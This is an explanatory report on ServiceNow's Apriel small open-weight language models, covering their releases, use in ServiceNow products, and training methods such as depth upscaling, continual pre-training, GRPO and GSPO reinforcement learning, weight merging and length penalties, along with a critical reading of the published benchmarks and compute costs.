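# ServiceNow's Apriel family of small open-weight language models

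## What are the Apriel models, and why does ServiceNow build its own?

Apriel is a family of language models that ServiceNow has released since April 2025. ServiceNow is an American company whose software runs the internal business of large organisations. When an employee reports a broken laptop or asks about benefits, for example, the platform routes the request to the right people, manages the approvals and tracks the work until it is finished. Customers run more than 80 billion such workflows a year, according to *ServiceNow powers actionable enterprise AI with OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). Many of the steps are writing tasks, such as summarising a case, noting how a technician fixed a fault or drafting a help article. ServiceNow's products use language models for these tasks, including its own and many from other companies.

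A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It calculates these predictions using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a 15-billion-parameter model takes up 30 gigabytes of memory on a GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic, before it processes any text. The large commercial labs mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data and code are public.

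Training usually goes in stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing time, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program or another model scores the model's own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most Apriel models are reasoning models, meaning ServiceNow trained them to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. This helps a good deal with mathematics and code. It also makes the models more expensive to run, because they have to generate every token of the trace, which can be thousands of tokens even for a short answer.

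### The releases

All the dates in the table except the first come from ServiceNow's December 2025 overview, *The Apriel model family*. The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and resell a model.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Starting model | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apriel-5B (Base and Instruct) | April 2025 | 4.8 billion | None (trained from scratch) | MIT |
| Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker | May 2025 | 15 billion | Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 (12 billion) | MIT |
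| Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker | September 2025 | 15 billion | Pixtral-12B | MIT |
| Apriel-H1 | November 2025 | 15 billion | Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker | MIT |
| Apriel-1.6-15B-Thinker | December 2025 | 15 billion | Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker | MIT |

The family also includes AprielGuard, which screens text for unsafe content, and two later models that aim at cheaper reasoning, Apriel-Reasoner and Super Apriel.

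ServiceNow's overview dates Apriel-5B to March 2025, but the model probably came out in April. The reporter Ken Yeung described it as an April release in The AI Economy's *ServiceNow Debuts Apriel, a Compact AI Model for Enterprise Use*, and wrote on May 6 in The Letter Two's *ServiceNow and Nvidia Debut Apriel Nemotron 15B, an Open-Source Reasoning Model* (2025) that the models had come out the month before. ServiceNow's own article about the model, *Apriel 5B*, cites a forecast dated April 9. Yeung also interpreted the name as a play on "April" and the Latin *aperire*, to open.

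### The missing middle

*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (Radhakrishna, Parikh, Sarda and colleagues, 2025), the ServiceNow team's paper on the first 15-billion-parameter Apriel model, explains the strategy most fully. The team saw two kinds of model on offer. Those that reasoned well had 30 to 180 billion parameters or more, and many organisations could not afford to run them. Small "edge" models of 2 to 7 billion parameters answered quickly but struggled with multi-step reasoning and with calling outside software tools. The team called the gap between them the "missing middle" and set out to fill it with a model that would fit into 40 to 80 GB of memory, respond fast enough for real-time work and reason about as well as much larger ones.

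The memory target amounts to the capacity of one high-end data-centre GPU, such as Nvidia's H100 with 80 GB. That has to hold both the model's parameters and its working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people the model serves at once. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB and leaves 16 GB for working memory, while a 15-billion-parameter model takes 30 GB and leaves 50 GB.

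Some organisations keep their software on their own premises, and a few keep it "air-gapped", on networks with no connection to the internet. These arrangements are common enough to matter among the banks, hospitals, telecom companies and government agencies that ServiceNow sells to. An air-gapped customer cannot use a model that runs only on its maker's servers. For everyone else, the argument for these models is mostly about money, because fewer parameters mean less arithmetic per token and a shorter reasoning trace means fewer tokens. ServiceNow promises lower running costs in its announcements but does not say how much lower, so outsiders cannot check how much it gains by using its own model instead of paying for another company's.

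Speed also matters to Torsten Scholak, who leads the research, because of reinforcement learning (RL). ServiceNow quotes him as saying, "If your models think slowly, your roadmap does too." RL requires a model to generate enormous numbers of practice answers, so a model that runs two or three times faster gets two or three times as much practice for the same money.

The weakest part of the case is the claim by Radhakrishna and colleagues that 15 billion parameters was the minimum for the enterprise reasoning they had in mind. They reported that 8- and 10-billion-parameter models, made by removing layers from a 12-billion-parameter one, did not "immediately" produce comparable reasoners, but they published no scores for these models. A model with layers removed is also a poor stand-in for one designed to be small, so the finding supports their choice of size but does not establish a minimum.

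### Apriel-5B

ServiceNow's first release, Apriel-5B, was an edge model and the only one in the table that the company trained from scratch. According to its model card, it has 4.83 billion parameters and was trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of text, with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Training used 480 H100 GPUs for a total of about 91,000 GPU-hours, or roughly eight days if all of them ran throughout. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, supplied computing power in the early phases.

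ServiceNow compared Apriel-5B with OLMo-2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Apriel-5B took 31% less computation to train and 2.3 times fewer GPU-hours. If the GPUs were comparable, Apriel-5B's training did about 1.6 times as much computation per GPU-hour, so a little more than half of the saving in GPU-hours came from using the hardware more efficiently and the rest from needing less computation. ServiceNow credits Fast-LLM, its own training software, which it has also published.

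Apriel-5B-Base only continues text. To make Apriel-5B-Instruct, which follows instructions, the team gave the base model continual pre-training (CPT), which is further next-token training on a new mix of data, and then SFT. At both stages, they trained several variants on overlapping data, each with more emphasis on a field such as code or mathematics, and merged them by averaging their weights. They finished with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and RL with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks where a program can check the answer.

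The model card compares the Instruct version with three larger models on 15 tests, of which these are a selection:

| Test | Apriel-5B | OLMo-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 49.6 | 43.9 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | 80.8 | 72.6 | 79.7 | 62.9 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 53.0 | 31.4 | 45.8 | 34.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.4 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
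| MBPP (short Python programs) | 45.8 | 28.0 | 59.0 | 57.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) | 29.2 | 26.6 | 37.7 | 35.1 |

Apriel's average lead over the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo depends on mathematics tests. Three of the 15 tests (MATH500, Minerva Math and AMC23) consist of competition problems, and the first two draw on the same collection. Without those three, Mistral-Nemo leads by 55.2 to 51.9. The Base version averages 58.7, level with OLMo-2 7B, behind Llama's 61.7 and well behind Mistral-Nemo's 66.0, though it has the best GSM8K score of the four.

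ServiceNow describes the Base model as strong among models under 5 billion parameters but, oddly, compares it with none of them. Its headline speed of about 1,250 tokens per second comes from a test with eight prompts at a time, 256 input tokens and 32 output tokens. The test fairly represents a short chat reply, but a buyer can learn little from it about speed on long documents.

None of this affected customers. Scholak told The AI Economy that Apriel-5B was "not a ServiceNow product" and that no customer environment ran it. It was a research exercise in low-cost training, and ServiceNow built its next model from another developer's weights.

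### Nvidia's part in the Nemotron model

ServiceNow announced the next model, Apriel Nemotron 15B, on May 6, 2025 at its annual customer conference, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the keynote. Despite its name, the model is ServiceNow's and not part of Nvidia's own Nemotron line. ServiceNow's press release, *ServiceNow and NVIDIA Fuel a New Class of Intelligent AI Agents* (2025), describes it as "developed in partnership with NVIDIA".

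Nvidia's *Your Service Teams Just Got a New Coworker* (2025) says the company supplied an open collection of post-training examples and NeMo, a software kit for building models. It also supplied the hardware for the later stages of training, which ran on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented computing service, hosted by Amazon. Radhakrishna and colleagues thank Nvidia's researchers for insights and data from their work on reasoning models, which "greatly accelerated our research", and explain that the model's name recognises this help.

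The weights came from Mistral-Nemo, not from a Nemotron model. Mistral-Nemo is a 12-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral, which ServiceNow enlarged and trained further. Nvidia helped Mistral build it in 2024, so Nvidia contributed indirectly. The paper lists only ServiceNow's language model lab as its author and mentions Nvidia's researchers only in the acknowledgments. It is unclear how much Nvidia's NeMo software was used, since ServiceNow later credited the training to its own Fast-LLM and PipelineRL.

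Nvidia's help continued after that. ServiceNow used Nemotron text in training Apriel-1.5 and trained Apriel-1.6 on newer Nvidia chips through DGX Cloud.

### What reached ServiceNow's products

ServiceNow said in an October 28, 2025 press release about its work with Nvidia that Apriel Nemotron 15B was in production, and the December overview repeated this. The technical documents for customers describe a slightly different model. ServiceNow's product model card of September 10, 2025 covers version 2.0 of the company's small language model under the name "Apriel 13B". This model too starts from Mistral-Nemo, enlarged to 13 billion parameters and 44 layers. The next two training stages match the 15-billion-parameter recipe, including the token counts, but the fine-tuning differs. It uses about 2.7 million examples, many of them about ServiceNow's own scripting, workflows and support cases.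 Roughly 1.1 million of the examples have no reasoning trace, so that the model can also answer directly.

"Apriel Nemotron 15B in production" is probably an imprecise reference to the smaller Apriel 13B, although ServiceNow may run both. Customers can use Apriel 13B only through ServiceNow's platform, and benchmark scores for the downloadable 15-billion-parameter models don't apply to it.

Apriel 13B's scores are the best argument for building in-house. On a test of turning a plain-language request into a ServiceNow workflow, ServiceNow reports that the model scored 79.3 for getting the right steps in the right order, against 74.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and 59.3 for GPT-4.1 Mini. In Japanese, it addressed people by the correct name and honorific 74% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-4.1 Mini. ServiceNow wrote the workflow test, which has only 108 items, and trained the model on that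 kind of task, so one would expect it to win. Still, a company that needs workflows written cares about performance on that task. The model did worse than OpenAI's on tests outside this kind of work, scoring 67.1 on general JavaScript against 87.8 for GPT-5, and 16.1 on long, shifting conversations against 33.7 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

ServiceNow seems to have drawn the same conclusion about where to use it. When version 2.0 became the default for new and upgrading customers on October 16, 2025, Ashley Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, explained on the company's site that the small model serves "creators", who build applications and workflows, and "fulfillers", the staff who resolve requests. A large model serves the people who make the requests and runs agentic workflows, in which the software plans and acts for itself. The Apriel 13B card also lists agentic workflows among its uses, so the division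 may be less strict than Snyder described.

According to ServiceNow's model card, the large model is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, used "as-is" with no fine-tuning. The reasons listed on the card are strong reasoning, skill with tools, and the ability to run on a single 80 GB GPU on a customer's premises, which nearly match the specifications of the missing middle. Three months after ServiceNow presented Apriel Nemotron 15B as an engine for AI agents, a much richer lab had released a free model that fit the same memory limit, and ServiceNow used that model for its agents.

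ServiceNow uses models it reaches over the internet for other work. In early 2026, its card for third-party models assigned Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Build Agent, a tool that plans and writes applications, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Predictive Intelligence. The card listed the same broad set of duties for GPT-5.2 and several other models, including summarising, conversation and agentic applications, so it doesn't show which of those models handles which task.

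Apriel 2.0 was supposed to strengthen ServiceNow's in-house models. The company announced it in October 2025 as the next generation of an "open model family", able to read screenshots and forms, and expected it to be in production by the first quarter of 2026. According to The Letter Two's *ServiceNow and Nvidia Unveil Apriel 2.0, a Compact Open Model* (2025), ServiceNow confirmed that the model has 15 billion parameters but shared no benchmark results. ServiceNow's product documentation, *Now LLM Service updates* (2026), last revised on May 27, 2026, lists version 2 as the newest small model and does not mention Apriel 2.0. The model may have shipped late, under another name, or not at all, and there is no evidence of downloadable weights.

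Meanwhile, ServiceNow's ties to OpenAI have grown. In January 2026 the two companies signed a three-year agreement that made OpenAI's models "a preferred intelligence capability" on ServiceNow's platform. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and ServiceNow partner to embed AI agents across business software* (2026) reported that ServiceNow had committed revenue to OpenAI under the agreement. Such a commitment gives ServiceNow a reason to send work to OpenAI even where a small model would do. On October 28, 2026, OpenAI announced an expansion in *OpenAI and ServiceNow expand partnership across enterprise workflows*. ServiceNow's products will include more of OpenAI's models and agents for building applications, resolving IT requests and dealing with security problems, and ServiceNow's workflows will become available inside ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. All ServiceNow employees are also to get ChatGPT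 Work and Codex.

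## How was a 12-billion-parameter model turned into a 15-billion-parameter reasoner?

ServiceNow's team built Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker in four stages. They enlarged Mistral-Nemo-Base, a 12-billion-parameter model, by copying some of its layers. They then trained it on text full of worked reasoning, fine-tuned it on example answers and finished with reinforcement learning (RL). For Apriel-1.5, whose paper is subtitled "Mid-training is all you need", they started from a model that could also read images and followed much the same path but skipped the RL.

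### Depth upscaling

Mistral-Nemo is a stack of 40 layers. Each layer takes a list of 5,120 numbers for every token, computes a correction, adds it to the list, and passes the result to the next layer. Because the list stays the same length, an engineer can insert a copy of a layer and the model will still run. It will predict worse at first, because training had fitted each layer to the output of the one below. Depth upscaling means copying layers this way and then training the larger model until it recovers and, with luck, improves.

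The team drew on *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023), in which Kim, Park and colleagues at the South Korean company Upstage built a 48-layer model from two copies of a 32-layer model. They removed the last eight layers from one copy and the first eight from the other, then joined the remaining pieces. Stacking the copies whole would have made layer 32 feed into layer 1, whose weights suit very different input. With the cuts, layer 24 feeds into layer 9, which is a smaller jump. The new model at first scored lower than the original, but it recovered quickly with further training.

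ServiceNow's team enlarged the model by copying layers from the middle of the stack, according to *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker*. They also tried making new layers by averaging existing ones, but copying gave the lowest error at the start of training. Widening the model by enlarging the inner part of each layer was so unstable at the start that they left it for later.

Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) point out in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* that copying a layer leaves some weights in the wrong places, because a unit in one layer often does a different job from the unit in the same position in the next. They rearranged the units to match before blending two neighbouring layers into a new one, and their models beat those with plain copies after 1.5 billion tokens of further training. ServiceNow trained for 100 billion tokens, so misplaced weights at the start probably did little harm.

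The enlarged model's size depends on its number of layers. Each layer has about 0.27 billion parameters, based on the dimensions in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407*. About 52 million of these are for attention, which passes information between tokens, and 3 × 5,120 × 14,336, or about 220 million, are for the block that processes each token separately. Forty layers have 10.9 billion parameters, and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back add 1.3 billion. Apriel-1.5 has 48 layers, and the extra eight add about 2.2 billion. *Apriel-H1* (2025), a later ServiceNow paper, lists 50 layers for the Nemotron model and 44 for the Apriel 13B that customers use.

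| Model | Layers | Parameters added | Calculated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 40 | none | 12.2 billion |
| Apriel 13B | 44 | 1.1 billion | 13.3 billion |
| Apriel-1.5 (text part only) | 48 | 2.2 billion | 14.4 billion |
| Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker | 50 | 2.7 billion | 15.0 billion |

The team trained the enlarged Nemotron model on 100 billion tokens. Mistral has not released its training data, so the team substituted an existing open collection for half the mix to keep the model from losing what it had learned. The other half covered web pages, scientific writing, code and mathematics. During training, the model's score rose from 75% to 85% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 68% to 72% on MMLU (general knowledge). It finished ahead of the original Mistral-Nemo on 11 of 12 tests. The GSM8K figure is somewhat uncertain because the team reported 78.5% for the same model in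 a later comparison without explaining the difference.

The new layers' contribution to these gains is hard to determine because the team published no results from training the original 12-billion-parameter model on the same 100 billion tokens. The new text, rich in code and mathematics, would probably have improved that model too.

### Continual pre-training

The team next ran continual pre-training (CPT) on 68 billion tokens. Reasoning samples, each with a question, intermediate steps and an answer, made up 60% of the mix. Another 25% was chain-of-thought data (question-and-answer pairs with the working shown), and 15% was replay, ordinary text from the upscaling stage. The team joined the parts of each sample into plain text, without the markers that separate user from assistant in a chat. They trained on every token, including the questions, whereas in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they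 trained only on the answers. They then averaged the weights from three points in the CPT run.

ServiceNow ran an ablation to test the effect of continual pre-training (CPT). It gave the model from before CPT and the model from after it the same small round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 15,000 reasoning samples, then compared the results.

| Test | Without CPT | With CPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 standard tests, before the SFT | 57.3 | 58.1 |
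| AIME'24, after the SFT | 16.0 | 58.0 |
| AIME'25, after the SFT | 18.4 | 46.0 |
| AMC23, after the SFT | 59.5 | 96.0 |
| MATH-500, after the SFT | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), after the SFT | 37.2 | 46.5 |

AIME is a hard American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems a year across two papers. The model solved about 17 of the 2024 problems with CPT, compared with about 5 without it.

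Before the SFT, the average score rose by less than a point from one model to the other. The rise came entirely from IFEval, a test of following instructions, which went from 22 to 37. Without IFEval, the average falls by 0.4 points. MBPP, the only coding test in this comparison, fell from 66.6 to 63.2, although the team lists gains of up to 20% in mathematics and coding among its contributions.

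The most likely explanation is that the standard tests mostly call for short answers, which give a model little room to reason. CPT had taught the model to work through long problems, and a small amount of SFT made it do so reliably. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, found a similar delayed effect at Nvidia when they trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch. Adding a small set of high-quality reasoning data to an already diverse mix made little difference at first but improved results by 4% after SFT.

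The comparison is uneven, however, because the model with CPT had trained on more than 150 times as much reasoning text as the model without it. At no more than 16,000 tokens each, the 15,000 SFT samples hold at most about 240 million tokens, while the reasoning samples in the CPT mix came to about 41 billion. The experiment shows that a model does better with a great deal of reasoning data than with very little, but not that CPT is a better way to use the data than SFT, because the team never trained the other model on the same 41 billion tokens through SFT.

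Akter and colleagues came closer to testing this, and found that models pre-trained without reasoning data could not catch up through heavier SFT. But the models they compared these with had reasoning data from the very start of training. ServiceNow added it to a finished model, so the finding supports CPT only loosely.

### Fine-tuning, GRPO and merging

The full SFT had to cover several skills, and the team found that training on all of them together made some worse, though it helped in places, as when training on mathematics improved coding. As with Apriel-5B, they compromised by training separate models on overlapping data and merging them. Merging works when the models have only recently diverged from the same starting model, because their weights are still close enough to average.

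One model trained on a million examples from all fields, with slightly more weight on instruction-following, tool use, coding and answering from retrieved documents. Another made eight passes over 200,000 examples with extra mathematics, and the team kept the version from the seventh pass. Each mathematics problem came with at least three or four different solutions, which probably made it harder for the model to memorise one.

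For RL, the team used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. In the standard form of GRPO, the answer's "advantage" is then

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training slightly raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it slightly when the advantage is negative. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the changes.

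If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The team therefore had the fine-tuned model try about 100,000 mathematics problems eight times each, and kept the 18,000 on which it got at least one answer right and at least three wrong.

All the rewards came from fixed rules. The program first checked that the reasoning and the final answer were inside the correct tags. On 30,000 Python and JavaScript tasks, the reward was the share of test cases that the code passed. Another 14,000 prompts set checkable requirements, such as length and format, and about 32,000 required the model to call one or more software tools. The tool tasks lasted a single turn, so the model did not practice responding to tool outputs.

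The team alternated training with merging, and produced seven intermediate versions on the way to the final model:

| Version | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| A | SFT on a million examples from all fields |
| B | SFT on 200,000 examples with extra mathematics |
| C | 50% A, 50% B |
| D | GRPO, starting from A |
| E | 50% C, 50% D |
| F and G | More GRPO, starting from E |
| Final model | 30% E, 30% F, 40% G |

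F and G were better than E at calling tools and at answering from company documents, but slightly worse at AIME. The team used the last merge to recover some of the lost math performance. Since F and G both started from E, the blend equals E plus 30% of the changes that led to F and 40% of those that led to G, which in effect weakens the last round of RL.

They credit the specialise-and-merge approach with gains of more than 7% on AIME'24 and more than 5% on a tool-calling test, but published no scores for versions A to G. Kim and colleagues did publish scores for their merges, with mixed results. Two fine-tuned versions of SOLAR averaged 70.0 and 70.9 over six tests, and merging them produced a model averaging 71.1. Merging two later versions, which averaged 73.1 and 73.4, produced one averaging 73.2.

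### Apriel-1.5

Apriel-1.5 began as Pixtral-12B, Mistral's model for text and images. Pixtral's vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, and a small network called the projector converts them into a form the decoder can process alongside words. The decoder, which produces the text, has the same 40-layer design as Mistral-Nemo.

Radhakrishna, Tiwari, Shukla and colleagues (2025, *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker*) added eight layers to the decoder and trained it on text alone, half of which was replay data. The projector still suited the old decoder, so they then froze the rest of the model and retrained the projector on image captions, documents and questions about pictures.

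ServiceNow divided continual pretraining into two stages. In the first, it trained the whole model. Half of the tokens came from text on mathematics, science, code and general knowledge, 20% were replayed from earlier training, and 30% came from material with images, such as charts, scanned documents and problems with diagrams. For the second stage, ServiceNow turned large collections of raw images into exercises in which the model had to reconstruct a masked region, match a cropped detail to the right picture, locate objects or count them. It varied the difficulty by altering the images.

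To measure the effect of the second stage, the team gave the models from the end of each stage the same SFT on 17,000 text-only reasoning samples. All nine image scores were higher with the second stage, by 2.3 to 9.7 points. The largest gain, from 53.0 to 62.7, came on the "vision-dominant" part of MathVerse, where most of the information in a mathematics problem is in the diagram. The second-stage model had also trained for longer, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind. The team reported no text scores for these two models, so it is unclear whether the image exercises weakened text reasoning.

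The main supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run used more than 2 million examples, all text, so any improvement in reasoning about images at this stage had to carry over from text. After four passes through the data, the team started two short runs from the resulting model. One made four more passes through a quarter of the data, and the other added longer examples of up to 49,152 tokens. The team averaged the weights of these two models to produce the released model.

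### Is mid-training all you need?

ServiceNow uses "mid-training" to mean CPT and SFT together, and in that sense the slogan is accurate. ServiceNow states that it applied no RL to Apriel-1.5, yet the model matched the scores of some much larger models. The team argued that leaving out RL also made it easier to judge what mid-training contributes.

The team could not afford to train a larger model to write the SFT answers, so they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that this model was trained to reason with RL techniques similar to those behind o3, one of the company's commercial reasoning models. Training on another model's answers is a form of distillation. If RL had taught gpt-oss-120b to check its results or drop a failing approach, Apriel-1.5 could have learned the same habits by imitation.

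In a small experiment, the team compared gpt-oss-120b with another teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The resulting students scored 74.0 and 75.3 on AIME'25, and the team chose gpt-oss-120b because it was cheaper to run. But DeepSeek also trained R1 with RL. A fair test of the slogan would need a teacher trained without RL, and the team reported no such test.

Filtering the answers also somewhat resembles RL. The team checked them by running code or using a language model as a judge, and discarded the ones that failed. RL uses the same kind of signal, but on the model's own attempts, and the model also learns from its failures.

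Other research suggests that mid-training works better as preparation for RL than as a replacement for it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study that controlled every stage of training, found that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in the training data, using the same amount of computation. ServiceNow returned to RL for its next model, according to the model card, *Apriel 1.6 15B Thinker*. Still, Apriel-1.5 suggests that a small lab can skip RL when a bigger lab has already paid for it and released the resulting model for free.

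### The computing bill

A common rule of thumb estimates that training takes 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the weights should change. The Nemotron model's upscaling and CPT therefore took 6 × 15 billion × 168 billion, or about 1.5 × 10²², operations. Apriel-5B, which ServiceNow trained from scratch, took 6 × 4.83 billion × 4.5 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²³. Upscaling and CPT thus used about 12% as much computation as training Apriel-5B, even though the Nemotron model is about three times the size.

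This leaves out SFT and RL, whose token counts the team did not publish. Even if every example in the two SFT runs and every practice answer in RL had reached the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, and RL had gone through its prompts once or twice, the total would still be only about 3.3 × 10²², a quarter of Apriel-5B's.

Mistral's original training is a far bigger omission. Mistral has not said how many tokens it used, but if it used as many as Apriel-5B, the training took about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, more than 20 times what ServiceNow used for upscaling and CPT. The team claims that upscaling needed less than 20% of the computation of training a 15-billion-parameter model from scratch. They don't specify the length of that training run, but the claim holds for any run of more than 500 billion tokens and is modest by current standards.

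Apriel-1.5, ServiceNow's second reasoning model, took much more compute. ServiceNow reports that training took seven days on 640 H100 GPUs, but doesn't specify which stages this covers. That is about 107,500 GPU-hours, so ServiceNow used more GPU-hours to improve Mistral's model than the 91,000 it had used to train its own small model, Apriel-5B. If the GPUs worked as efficiently as they did for Apriel-5B, they performed about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, ten times the estimate for the Nemotron model's upscaling and CPT. OpenAI used about 20 times as many GPU-hours, 2.1 million, to train the model that wrote the answers Apriel-1.5 was trained on.

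## How did later versions make reasoning cheaper?

The compute a reasoning model uses for an answer is the number of tokens times the average compute per token. ServiceNow has worked on reducing both. In Apriel-1.6 and Apriel-Reasoner, it used reinforcement learning (RL) to shorten the reasoning traces. In Apriel-H1 and Super Apriel, it replaced much of the attention, because attention uses more compute for each new token as the text grows.

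### Why long answers are slow

Each time the model writes a token, every attention layer compares the current position with all the earlier ones. The model stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In Apriel-1.6, each of the 48 layers stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers per token, or about 0.2 megabytes per token in total. The keys and values for a 32,000-token answer therefore take up 6.3 GB by the time it ends. A GPU with 50 GB free after loading the weights can work on about eight such answers at once.

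For every new token, the GPU has to reread all the stored keys and values, and moving that data takes longer than the arithmetic. It also reads the model's weights once per step, however many answers it is writing, so with fewer answers in memory, each read of the weights produces fewer tokens. In *Super Apriel*, Ostapenko, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect on one H100. With full attention, the model produced 1,722 tokens per second when every answer ran to 8,000 tokens, 911 at 16,000 and 328 at 32,000. Cutting a trace by a third therefore saves more than a third of the GPU time, because the last tokens take the longest to generate.

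### Apriel-1.6

For Apriel-1.6, ServiceNow kept most of the Apriel-1.5 recipe and changed the data. It added synthetic text on reasoning, knowledge, code and creative writing to the first stage of continual pre-training (CPT), along with more charts, documents and pictures of text. Before the image-focused second stage, it added a text-only run on sequences of about 49,000 tokens. Upscaling and CPT took about 10,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 107,500 H100 GPU-hours for Apriel-1.5, because a GB200 is a much faster chip and the newer figure leaves out supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL.

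Supervised fine-tuning used 2.4 million text examples with reasoning traces, and a short run with images followed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers and penalized wordiness or broken formatting. ServiceNow included simple questions so that the model would learn to answer them directly.

The RL method was GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), which, like the Nemotron model's GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. Both methods have to allow for the fact that the model has changed a little since it wrote the answer, by calculating how much more or less likely the current model is to write it. GRPO does this token by token, although the reward is for the whole answer, and Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, blame this mismatch for unstable training. GSPO uses a single ratio for an answer *y* of *n* tokens:

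*s* = (probability of *y* under the current model / probability of *y* under the older model)^(1/*n*)

The root keeps long and short answers on the same scale. Once *s* has moved too far from 1, training on that answer no longer moves the model further in that direction.

ServiceNow reports that Apriel-1.6 used over 30% fewer reasoning tokens than Apriel-1.5 while doing as well or better on most tests. It gives no token counts from before the RL stage, so the new fine-tuning data may account for part of the reduction.

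### Apriel-Reasoner

Pardinas and colleagues published a more controlled experiment in April 2026. They applied RL to the text part of Apriel-1.5, which had not been trained with RL before, so they could attribute changes in behaviour to their own training. ServiceNow's research site lists the paper under a different title, *Apriel-1.5-OpenReasoner*. The company has published the training recipe but not the trained model.

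The prompts came from public datasets in five fields. Mathematics was meant to make up 40% of the model's attempts, code 25%, logic puzzles 15%, and instruction-following and tool calls 10% each. These shares tend to drift because a tool call finishes long before a hard programming problem. In the first logged batch, tool calls made up 20.5% of finished attempts and puzzles only 5.7%. The team had the sampler draw more prompts from any field that was below its target, which brought every share to within 0.05 percentage points of its target. They didn't train a model without this correction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The chosen run took about 36 hours on 64 H100s, or about 2,300 GPU-hours, not counting the trials used to choose the settings.

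The team capped answers at *L* = 16,000 tokens and penalised length only in the last *B* = 2,000. For an answer of *l* tokens that ends in this zone, the penalty is

*P* = ((*L* − *B*) − *l*) / *B*

which falls from 0 at 14,000 tokens to −1 at 16,000. The reward is

*r* = *R* + *λP*

where *R* is the score for the task itself, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A plain length penalty sets *λ* to 1 for every answer. Pardinas and colleagues made it depend on difficulty: for a correct answer, *λ* is the share of the eight attempts at that problem that succeeded. Wrong answers and those cut off at the limit still take the full penalty.

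For example, a correct answer of 15,000 tokens, for which *P* is −0.5, scores 1 − 7/8 × 0.5 = 0.56 on an easier problem where seven of the eight attempts succeeded, and 1 − 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.94 on a harder one where it was the only success. If the other six correct answers to the easier problem were short and scored 1, and the wrong one scored 0, the group's mean is 0.82, so training makes the long answer less likely even though it is correct. On the harder problem, the long answer scores far above the seven failures, so training reinforces it.

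A plain penalty would also reinforce that single success. The new and plain penalties differ more on problems of medium difficulty. For example, if three of eight attempts succeed, one of them using 15,000 tokens, and the failures score 0, the long answer's advantage is 1.01 under the new penalty and 0.44 under the plain one.

The team also trained a version with the plain penalty but otherwise the same set-up. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

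| Test | Apriel-1.5 | Plain penalty | Apriel-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | 73.3 (16,600) | 71.7 (11,100) | 78.3 (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.8 (10,500) | 68.9 (4,500) | 69.8 (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro | 76.4 (3,500) | 75.6 (1,500) | 77.3 (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4 (14,900) | 67.7 (7,000) | 70.8 (7,400) |

Answers became 32% shorter on AIME'25 and about half as long on LiveCodeBench. The accuracy gain is large only on LiveCodeBench. Scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro changed by about a point, and AIME'25 has just 30 problems. All the models had to finish within 32,000 tokens. ServiceNow elsewhere lists a score of 88 for Apriel-1.5 on AIME'25, so some of its long answers here may have been cut off at that limit, and part of Apriel-Reasoner's gain may come from finishing within it.

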